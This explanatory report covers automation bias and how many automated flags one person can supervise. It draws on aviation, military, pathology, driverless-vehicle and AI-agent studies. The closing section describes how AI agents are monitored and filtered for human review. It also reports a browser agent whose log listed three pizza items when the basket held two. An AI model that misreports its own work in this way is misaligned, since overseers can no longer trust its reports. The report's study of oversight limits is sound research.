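| **Transmitter went silent** | Radar, signals from other ships nearby | Other ships in the area went silent at the same time |
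| **Heading for the rocks** | Course, speed, past trips | The ship always turns just before this point |
| **Stopped beside another ship** | Both identities, the day's notices | One of them is a fuel barge making a planned delivery |

The last column matters most, because a reading can fit a flag without supporting it. Smugglers may sail slowly at night, but fishing boats do too, so a slow speed hardly helps to tell them apart. An officer with little time should start with the reading most likely to overturn the flag.

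A single check may not be enough to rule out danger. A red dot above the strict threshold has a 42% chance of being dangerous, or odds of about 0.72 to 1. Suppose a long gap between reports explains the jump for 80% of the harmless ships with this flag but only 10% of the dangerous ones. Finding such a gap divides the odds by eight and lowers the chance of danger to about 8%. A port that considers a missed smuggler 19 times as bad as a wasted patrol should still send a boat, because its cut-off for sending one is 5%.

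A second reading of the same strength would lower the chance to about 1%, but only if it is independent of the first. A ship's position and declared speed both come from its own AIS transmitter, so radar is a better second source. The officer can also radio the ship, ask it to change course and see whether it does, much as Manzey's students had to test the hardest faults.

The order in which the officer looks at the information also affects how much they rely on the map. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely more on an AI system if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. An officer can't avoid seeing that a dot is red, but can look at the ship's track and readings before opening the map's explanation.

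A check can fail in three ways. The officer may open no readings, may stop before reaching the decisive one, or may open all of them without noticing that they contradict the flag. In each case the boat goes to the same harmless ship, so researchers who record only the final decision can't tell which failure occurred.

### Wrong advice in cockpits and command centres

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested how pilots responded to wrong advice during a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% followed the advice. Of the pilots with a traditional paper checklist, 25% made the same error, so the situation was evidently confusing even without the automated advice.

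In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% of them recalled other signs of fire that had not been there.

Shutting down an engine can be a sensible precaution if the aircraft can fly safely without it, so the decision alone is weak evidence of automation bias. The false memories are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the message affected what the pilots believed they had seen. An officer who has sent a boat to a harmless ship might likewise sincerely report evidence that never existed. A port investigating such an error should therefore check the log of which readings the officer opened, as well as asking what the officer remembers.

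Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) measured how wrong advice affected decisions in a simulated military command task. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They chose correctly 89% of the time without an aid and 70% of the time when an aid gave wrong advice.

On these figures, if wrong advice always reduced accuracy to 70%, an aid that was right 80% of the time would have to raise accuracy to about 94% when its advice was correct just to match unaided accuracy. An aid that was right only 60% of the time could not match it even if people made no errors when the advice was correct. Such an aid might still be useful, since reliable advice shortened decision times.

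The harm done by an aid's errors also depended on whether the aid only organised information about the targets or recommended a decision. When the aids were right 80% of the time, errors did more harm if the aid recommended decisions. When they were right 60% of the time, errors by both types of aid did harm. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had found a similar difference in 2001 with pilots dealing with aircraft icing. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, inaccurate aids made pilots perform worse than they did without help, especially if the aid recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was.

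A red dot on a live risk map is closer to information than to a recommended decision such as "send patrol". These two studies suggest that adding that message would make wrong flags more harmful, even if the risk scores stayed the same.

### What people did with the contrary evidence

Manzey and colleagues could distinguish a partial check from a full one because their simulation hid each reading until a participant clicked on it. Each click showed the reading for ten seconds, and the computer recorded which readings each participant had opened.

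The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run the life-support system and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. In one of these groups the aid did nothing more, in another it also listed the repair steps, and in the third it carried out the repair once the student accepted the diagnosis. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

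The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The share who followed the wrong advice was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the second and 36% with the most automated. These groups were too small to rule out a difference like the one Rovira and colleagues found.

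Of the 18 students, 11 had opened every reading they needed and seven had left out at least one. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, so even counting the last fault, which the aid misdiagnosed, they got about 98% of the 19 right, compared with about 91% for those working alone. The aid would be worth using if all errors were equally serious, but not if the fault it misdiagnosed could destroy the capsule.

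A second experiment investigated why full checks failed. It used the most automated aid with 88 students and stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which readings the student had opened and what they showed. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| **Left out an essential reading** | 6 |
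| **Opened every essential reading but could not report correctly what they showed** | 4 |
| **Opened every essential reading, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway** | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people carry out a check without paying attention to the result.

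Their memories may also have changed after the decision, as the pilots' memories of a fire seem to have done. The unchanged reading times in the first experiment favour inattention, but neither result rules out the other explanation. The table covers only 11 students, so the proportions could be very different in another group.

A port can therefore use a log of opened readings to prove that a check was incomplete, but not to judge whether a complete check was done well. A supervisor could occasionally ask the officer what a reading showed and compare the answer with the record.

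### The first wrong flag after a run of correct ones

Half the students in the second experiment saw the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an earlier error. The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given beforehand, five or 20, made no significant difference.

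In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure lost trust in the aid, then slowly regained it as the aid kept working, but their checking hardly changed. They opened an average of 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. An officer's stated trust in the map may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully that officer checks it.

These experiments can't be used to predict how many officers would accept a first wrong flag. The share was 43% in the first experiment and 20% in the second. It was 21% and 75% in two earlier studies by the same research group that used a similar task.

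The idea of a first failure also applies to only some flags on a risk map. Officers using the example map see wrong flags on every shift, so they are more likely to tire of checking than to believe that every flag is right. A first failure is more dangerous with a rule that is almost never wrong, such as a collision warning that has been correct for two years.

Missing advice appears to do less harm than wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let participants in a process-control simulation get used to a perfect aid. The aid then failed without warning, giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. The group with no diagnosis took longer and was somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell far more in the group with the wrong diagnosis.

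This result concerns advice that visibly disappears. The closest equivalent on a map would be a dot that turns grey because the software can't compute a score. An officer who sees a grey dot knows that somebody has to assess the vessel by hand. The officer gets no such cue when a dangerous vessel stays green, so the experiment gives no reason to think that misses on a risk map are less serious than false alarms.

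### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias: people save effort by following the machine, they believe its judgement is better than their own, or they feel that it shares the responsibility. All three could affect an officer at once, but each needs a different remedy.

Effort partly explains what Manzey and colleagues found. Their students opened 97.6% of the essential readings for the simplest faults but completed 91.1% of the steps for the hardest ones. The group whose aid also carried out repairs skipped the most steps on the hardest faults, usually opening the readings but leaving out the extra interventions. A port officer might similarly read a ship's speed but not make the radio call needed to check whether the flag was right.

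An earlier experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, which used a similar task, found that a highly automated aid had the opposite effect. The aid waited for a fixed time and then acted unless the participant stopped it. People with this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the repairs themselves. They may have done so because they gained nothing by agreeing quickly. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the comparison hard to interpret.

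Some evidence also suggests that people follow advice more readily when they believe it comes from a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants judged from a stranger's past choices whether that person would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% chose to cooperate without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. However, unlike an officer, who can open a ship's readings, these participants could not check whether the advice was right.

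The belief that computers are superior may matter less when checking is hard work. In an early study by Skitka and colleagues, in which all the evidence was easy to see, this belief strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice. In a later study, the link was weak. The researchers suggested that attention and effort matter more when people have to look for the evidence.

In the largest test of these explanations, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions in an annotation task, in which people label or transcribe data. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they reported, and whether accurate work earned extra money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, cites the study as evidence about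 automation bias.

People who had to correct errors put less effort into the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers assigned this requirement at random, so the result is good evidence that the extra work of correcting errors causes over-reliance. An officer using a map who can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a form to reject it has the same incentive to agree.

Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors, while those who viewed it favourably relied on it too much. This is weaker support for the belief explanation, because the researchers measured attitudes and did not change them, so sceptical participants may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The experiment did not test shared responsibility, and reviewing annotations has much lower stakes than sending out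 a patrol.

The best evidence here on responsibility comes from the 1998 study of pilots. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable, so it isn't clear that the feeling caused the checking.

Institutions can also make it safer to agree with a system than to disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of tools that predict reoffending but still preferred to use them, because doing so lowered their own professional risk. An officer who expects blame for ignoring a red dot, but none for sending a boat needlessly, may follow every flag without trusting the map. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this kind of compliance as automation bias. Teaching the officer about the map's errors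 would not help, because the officer already knows about them.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. Automation bias might be expected to increase because an officer in a hurry has less time to open readings. But consulting an aid also takes time, so people in a hurry could skip the advice instead of the check, which may explain the difference.

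Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the participants judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI system was real, and its estimates were very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

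The researchers counted a case as automation bias if a participant first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, which matters for genetic testing, and then switched to the wrong side after wrong AI advice. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

| | No countdown | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error without AI** | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
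| **Average error with AI** | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| **Cases of automation bias** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Average error in those cases** | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe. The evidence for greater severity is weak because each average in the last row comes from only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. If the cases are treated as independent, the 8.4-point difference is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

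The evidence is firmer that people in a hurry moved closer to the AI's estimates. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. People who had no time to examine an image may have been right to give the AI's estimate more weight, because the AI reduced the average error both with and without the countdown.

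The 7% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of automation bias. Some people would have crossed the 25% line on a second viewing even without AI advice, because such estimates vary from day to day. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so we can't tell how many of the 38 cases the AI caused. But the 560 assessments also include many in which the AI was right or the participant's first estimate was already wrong. Those cases couldn't count as automation bias under Rosbach and colleagues' definition, so the rate among the rest must be higher than 7%.

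### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Operating a battery was like using a live risk map, because the system tracked moving objects and classified them as threats, and the crew could fire on them.

The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several problems that existed before the crew made any decision. The Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered many such missiles used worldwide and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The battery's communications equipment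 was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic.

The crew accepted the classification and fired. They had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. According to the board, their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms. The board also judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

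The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's identification system had performed poorly, that the Patriot operated largely automatically, and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control. The board also noted that about 60 batteries had operated among 41,000 aircraft sorties, giving them millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could therefore lead a battery to fire on one.

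Jovchevski and colleagues present the shootings as an example of automation bias, citing a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings. They say the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

The Tornado, however, is a doubtful example by their own definition, which requires that evidence against the system's output was accessible, meaning that somebody with the operator's training could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. Knowing that some displays are unreliable is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a particular object classified as a missile is really an aircraft. The missing reply to the identification request supported the wrong classification, and the crew had no wider picture to compare it with.

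The shooting of the Tornado was mainly a failure of the system and of how the Army had equipped and trained its crews. The operators made the final error, but even a more sceptical crew would have had only about a minute and very little evidence. A port that wants its officers to overrule wrong flags needs to give them a second source of information before asking them to be more critical.

### Are experts less prone to it?

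Many experiments on AI advice use people who have no experience of the task and little reason to care about the result. Ziadeh and Knoche think this may explain why studies disagree about automation bias. They compared 13 studies, nine of which found evidence of it. In the four that didn't, the participants were all experts doing a task that fitted their work.

Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and asked them to make judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used experts but gave them tasks unlike their jobs. In three more, experts did their own kind of work, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker. These add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the exact counts are unreliable.

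The pattern is plausible, because a port officer can recognise a fishing boat's track at a glance and has a reason to avoid wasting a patrol. But the survey only sorts studies by whether they found an effect, not by how large it was, and it can't separate expertise from motivation or task difficulty. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to make predictions, which is harder than recognising something in front of them. Officers using risk maps have to do both. They can confirm that a transmitter is silent, but can only predict whether a ship will turn before it reaches the rocks.

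Other studies show that experts doing familiar work can still be misled. Every airline pilot in the 1998 study acted on the false fire message. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler prescribing cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information they could have used to check it.

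Experience did reduce reliance among the pathology professionals. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and estimated that each step up a band lowered reliance by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. The most experienced would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, all else being equal. Only two of the 28 had under five years' experience, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. In the 1998 pilot study, however, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors.

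The evidence suggests that the rates from online experiments are a poor estimate for port officers, and probably too high, but it does not show that experienced officers will notice a wrong flag.

### What is wrong with following the machine?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias can be a moral failure as well as a practical one. In weak automation bias, one of the two forms they distinguish, a person follows the system without looking at accessible evidence against it. They compare this to negligence because the person fails to take the care the situation requires. An officer who sends armed police to a ship without opening its data exposes the crew to a risk that a minute of checking could have avoided.

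In strong automation bias, a person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own only because of whose judgement it is. They accept that deference can be rational when a system is far better than people at a task they can't check in a reasonable time. They object to it when the operator has considered the contrary evidence and could tell from it that the system is wrong.

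Jovchevski and colleagues' first objection is that such deference undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to act on their own beliefs and values. An officer who thinks "this is a fishing boat" but acts as if it were a smuggler may be acting on conflicting beliefs. Deference may also weaken the officer's ability to revise beliefs. The researchers consider these two arguments limited in scope and put more weight on the concern that officers who habitually defer may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. Their second objection is that people in high-stakes roles have a duty to exercise human judgement, and an officer who defers in this way fails to fulfil it.

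Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that people may defer to a system because they lack confidence in their own judgement, which could be quite rational. They answer that trust is excessive when the system's abilities don't warrant it, regardless of how confident users are in their own judgement. Their example is a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy but accepts an AI system's high-risk label. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's, and so has a specific reason to distrust the label.

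The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that following a system against one's own judgement is usually a mistake. Suppose a map is right about 90% of ships and an officer about 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of ships. The map will be right on 27% of ships and the officer on 7%, so the map will be right in about four out of five disagreements. An officer who always deferred to the map would sometimes follow a wrong flag, but would make fewer errors than one who never did.

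The officer should overrule the map when there is a reason to think this case is among the fifth that the map gets wrong, such as the yacht race, which the algorithm did not take into account. A vague feeling that the ship looks harmless is a good enough reason only if the officer's past feelings of this kind have been more accurate than the map.

Strong automation bias is also hard to find in the data. Jovchevski and colleagues use the pathology study as an example, but its participants had made their correct estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's advice and may not have still held the same view. In Manzey's second experiment, only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis clearly knew that the readings contradicted it. Four others had opened all the evidence but could not correctly report what it showed. They may not have deferred to the machine over their own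 judgement, because they may never have formed one.

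## How many dots one person can supervise

An officer can judge a flagged vessel independently only if they have time to look at it properly. That depends on how many dots the map flags, how long each check takes and whether the flags arrive together.

### Adding up the checks

With both thresholds in use, the 1,000-vessel map shows about 17 red and 41 amber dots in an eight-hour shift. Suppose a full check takes six minutes, in which the operator reads the vessel's data, consults a second source such as radar, makes a radio call and writes a log entry.

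| What the officer checks | Checking time | Share of the shift | Dangerous vessels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red dots only** | 102 minutes | 21% | 7.3 |
| **Red and amber dots** | 348 minutes | 73% | 9.0 |

Checking the red dots takes about 14 minutes for each dangerous vessel among them, and checking the amber dots takes nearly two and a half hours for each. Checking all the red and amber dots leaves 132 minutes of the shift. If the officer also spent a minute on each of the 108 green dots just below the lenient threshold, only 24 minutes would remain for the radio, meals and everything else.

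*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. An officer who checks every flagged dot is busy slightly more than 70% of the time, but would be below 70% if each check took 15 seconds less. The figure is therefore better used as a warning than as a limit.

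### When flags arrive together

An average of 58 flags per shift is about 3.6 every half-hour, and the officer can check five in that time. But flags don't arrive evenly. If each vessel turns red or amber at a random moment, independently of the others, about one half-hour in six will have six or more flags. Some flags then have to wait, even though the officer has nothing to check for 27% of the shift.

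Queueing theory gives the average wait. If every check takes the same time S, and checks fill a share u of the officer's time, a new flag waits on average

u × S / (2 × (1 − u))

before the officer starts on it. For the red dots alone, this comes to about 50 seconds. For red and amber together it is about eight minutes, and if the officer were busy 90% of the time it would be 27 minutes. The wait grows much faster than the workload because a busy officer has few gaps in which to catch up. It would be longer still if some checks took far more time than others.

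If the officer always takes the next red dot first, the average wait falls to about three minutes for red dots and rises to ten for amber ones. Three minutes is still too long for a ferry that may hit a yacht in two, so an urgent flag has to interrupt a check already under way.

Real flags often share a cause, which makes the clusters worse. If 12 yachts turn amber at the start of a race, checking them takes 72 minutes. Because other vessels keep turning red and amber during that time, the officer would need almost four and a half hours on average to clear the backlog. Fog or a GPS fault could have the same effect, and accidents are also more likely at those times.

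A port can shorten the waits without hiring anyone by sharing work with another port. Suppose two ports each have one officer who is busy 73% of the time. If both officers take flags from a single queue, the average wait falls from about eight minutes to three and a half, because one officer can help while the other is overloaded. However, each officer then has to know both harbours.

### Fan-out

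Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back to that level. The number of robots one person can handle, called fan-out, is

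fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol drone can search for 30 minutes before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes five minutes. The fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, is then 30/5 + 1 = 7. Six drones fly on their own while the operator instructs the seventh, which is the "+ 1".

The formula also works for vessels that need attention only when the map flags them. If all 1,000 vessels stayed on the map for the whole shift, each would go about 138 hours between flags on average. With six-minute checks, the fan-out would be about 1,380 vessels. This is equivalent to the workload calculation, since 1,000 is 73% of 1,380. A port that used fan-out as its staffing rule could assign the officer another 380 vessels, which would leave no time for anything except checking flags.

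Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that robots ask for help one after another and that the operator notices each request at once. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, also criticise it for ignoring false alarms. On the example map, the officer spends six hours checking, nearly five of them on false alarms.

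Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise that the vehicle needs help. If each drone waits five minutes on average, the fan-out falls from seven to 30/10 + 1 = 4.

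This correction overstates the time lost to queues. While one drone waits, the operator is working on another, so the formula counts some of the same minutes twice. Waiting caused by lost awareness isn't counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell's experiment included it only when a vehicle needed help and the operator was doing nothing else.

### Four aircraft and sixteen missiles

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 participants, nine of whom had flying experience. Each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft on a map during two 30-minute missions. The aircraft flew themselves, but participants had to replan after unexpected events, seven times in the easier mission and 13 times in the harder one.

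Each group of three participants used a different display. The first group had a table of scheduled actions, and the second had the same information as a coloured timeline. The third group's timeline also highlighted busy periods and showed recommendations for avoiding them. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

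Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67% in the harder mission. The drop was smallest for the most automated display. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. Participants therefore lost more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to those they had noticed but could not yet deal with.

The group with recommendations had the most trouble. They became absorbed in fixing the busy periods the computer predicted and neglected the aircraft that needed help at that moment. By the revised formula, they were supervising more aircraft than they could handle. A port could cause the same problem by adding a panel of suggestions to its map, because reading suggestions is also work. However, each display was tested with three people, so the differences between groups could partly reflect who was in each one.

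Other experiments found higher limits. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a study in which people redirecting missiles in flight performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. They report a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft in air traffic studies. These limits don't apply directly to a risk map, because a missile that needs a new target demands far more attention than a ship whose dot stays green.

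The limit still applies when the operator has a veto. Cummings and colleagues say that the Patriot missile system, in its automatic mode, gave operators about 15 seconds to reject its decision. Suppose a port's map sent a patrol to every flagged vessel unless the officer objected within 30 seconds. An officer who checked every flag would already be busy when 73% of new flags arrived, so most patrols would leave before anyone had looked at the evidence. Even an officer who was free could not finish a proper check in time, because it takes six minutes.

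### Watching for rare events, hour after hour

The calculations so far assume that an officer works equally well all day, but people who watch for infrequent signals usually detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiments, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial once a second and pressed a key when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

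According to signal detection theory, watchers may miss more signals over time because they become worse at telling signals from everything else, which lowers d′, or less willing to report a doubtful signal. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that d′ falls mainly when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with something they remember, as officers do when they check a ship's course on a map against its earlier course. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar task, students working without an aid also took longer to find conflicts in the second hour than in the first.

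Professionals doing their normal work may be affected less. In 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a trial in English breast screening that covered nearly 1.2 million women. Two readers examine each woman's X-rays, often in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same cases. In the trial, some second readers worked in reverse order. This did not increase the number of cancers found, which suggests that detection did not fall much during a session. However, X-ray readers can set their own pace, while ships keep moving when an officer's attention drifts.

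People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, so some of the misses came from pressing the "no" key too quickly.

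Rarity, as well as haste, can make people miss targets. Karla Evans and colleagues slipped X-rays of known cancers into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the women had cancer.

Some of this caution is reasonable, since under the cost rule an officer should demand stronger evidence when danger is rarer. But people who rarely find anything also stop searching sooner. The map makes this problem worse, because only about one in 940 of the vessels left after flagging is dangerous. A more accurate map would make dangerous green dots even rarer, so each one would probably be harder to catch.

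### Shift length and rotation

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest performed almost as well as they had at the start. Rules for similar jobs also limit time on watch. British air traffic controllers normally work for at most two hours before a break of at least 30 minutes. European airport screeners normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes and then do something else for at least ten. The screeners' job is more like scanning green dots, since controllers spend much of their time talking to pilots and giving instructions.

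A port with two officers could have one check the flagged dots while the other scans the green ones, and have them swap roles every half-hour so that neither spends long searching for something that is almost never there. Swapping disrupts the work little if both sit at the same map and have followed the same traffic. Bringing in a replacement from outside the room disrupts it more, because the newcomer doesn't know what has happened in the past hour. A port should therefore have outgoing and incoming officers overlap for about a quarter of an hour, as process-plant operators did in Bainbridge's account.

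Rotation does nothing about rarity, because even a rested officer has probably found nothing among the green dots on most earlier shifts.

### Remote supervision of driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles also have to decide how many vehicles to assign to each staff member. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, so Waymo had less than two minutes of staff time per ride.

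These staff answer questions that a vehicle sends when its software is uncertain how to proceed, and the software can reject their advice. One person can cover so many vehicles because they do not have to watch them continuously, but they are therefore unlikely to catch a mistake if the vehicle does not send a question. This is equivalent to checking only the flagged dots on a risk map.

The website Human Progress cites the ratio as evidence that the vehicles handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the vehicles request help, because that also depends on how long each request takes. If 70 people were busy 70% of the time and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer about two requests per vehicle every hour. If each request took five minutes, they could answer one per vehicle every five hours.

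No public figure shows how often remote staff intervene. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies, and all seven refused to say, according to its March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. No federal standards govern the work, so there is no federal ratio of operators to vehicles. Human Progress says that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed this, but supervising three vehicles and supervising 43 may be quite different jobs.

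Help from a remote operator can also introduce errors. According to Markey's report, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A port therefore shouldn't assume that adding a person to a system always adds an independent check.

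A remote operator's workload also depends on what the display shows. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), researchers tested an interface that showed how likely each automated vehicle was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer started, and after ten seconds a visual alert appeared. The researchers sometimes removed the alert. Operators were more likely to intervene without it, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

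The researchers think people feel pressure to act when a vehicle is standing still, and that clear information about its state reassures them that they can leave it alone. On a port map, a ship that stops without explanation may likewise prompt a radio call that a "waiting for pilot" label would have prevented. Twenty such calls at three minutes each would take up an hour of the shift. A wrong label could be harmful, though, because it would give the officer a reason not to look.

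### Thousands of AI agents

Developers of AI agents work with far larger numbers than these. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of more than a billion.

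A second system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. These go through further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week.

Reviewing 50 cases at an hour each is a little more than one full-time job. If people spent six minutes on each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, Anthropic would need about 250 full-time reviewers. Automated filtering makes the human workload manageable, but people then see only about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Whether they see the right ones depends on what the filter misses, which can't be worked out from these figures.

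Experiments on how well people notice agents' errors have used far fewer agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with one coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

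This resembles the omission errors in the gauge experiments, except that anyone who looks at a gauge can see the fault, while a programmer has to devise a test that will reveal it. How often supervisors open an agent's work would therefore be an even worse measure of the quality of their checks than a port's log of opened dots.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a busy control desk. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, each participant and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when comparing aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items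 and the participant believed it, although the shopping basket held only two.

Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show how many errors came from dividing attention. In a later experiment, the same team had 12 participants test a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

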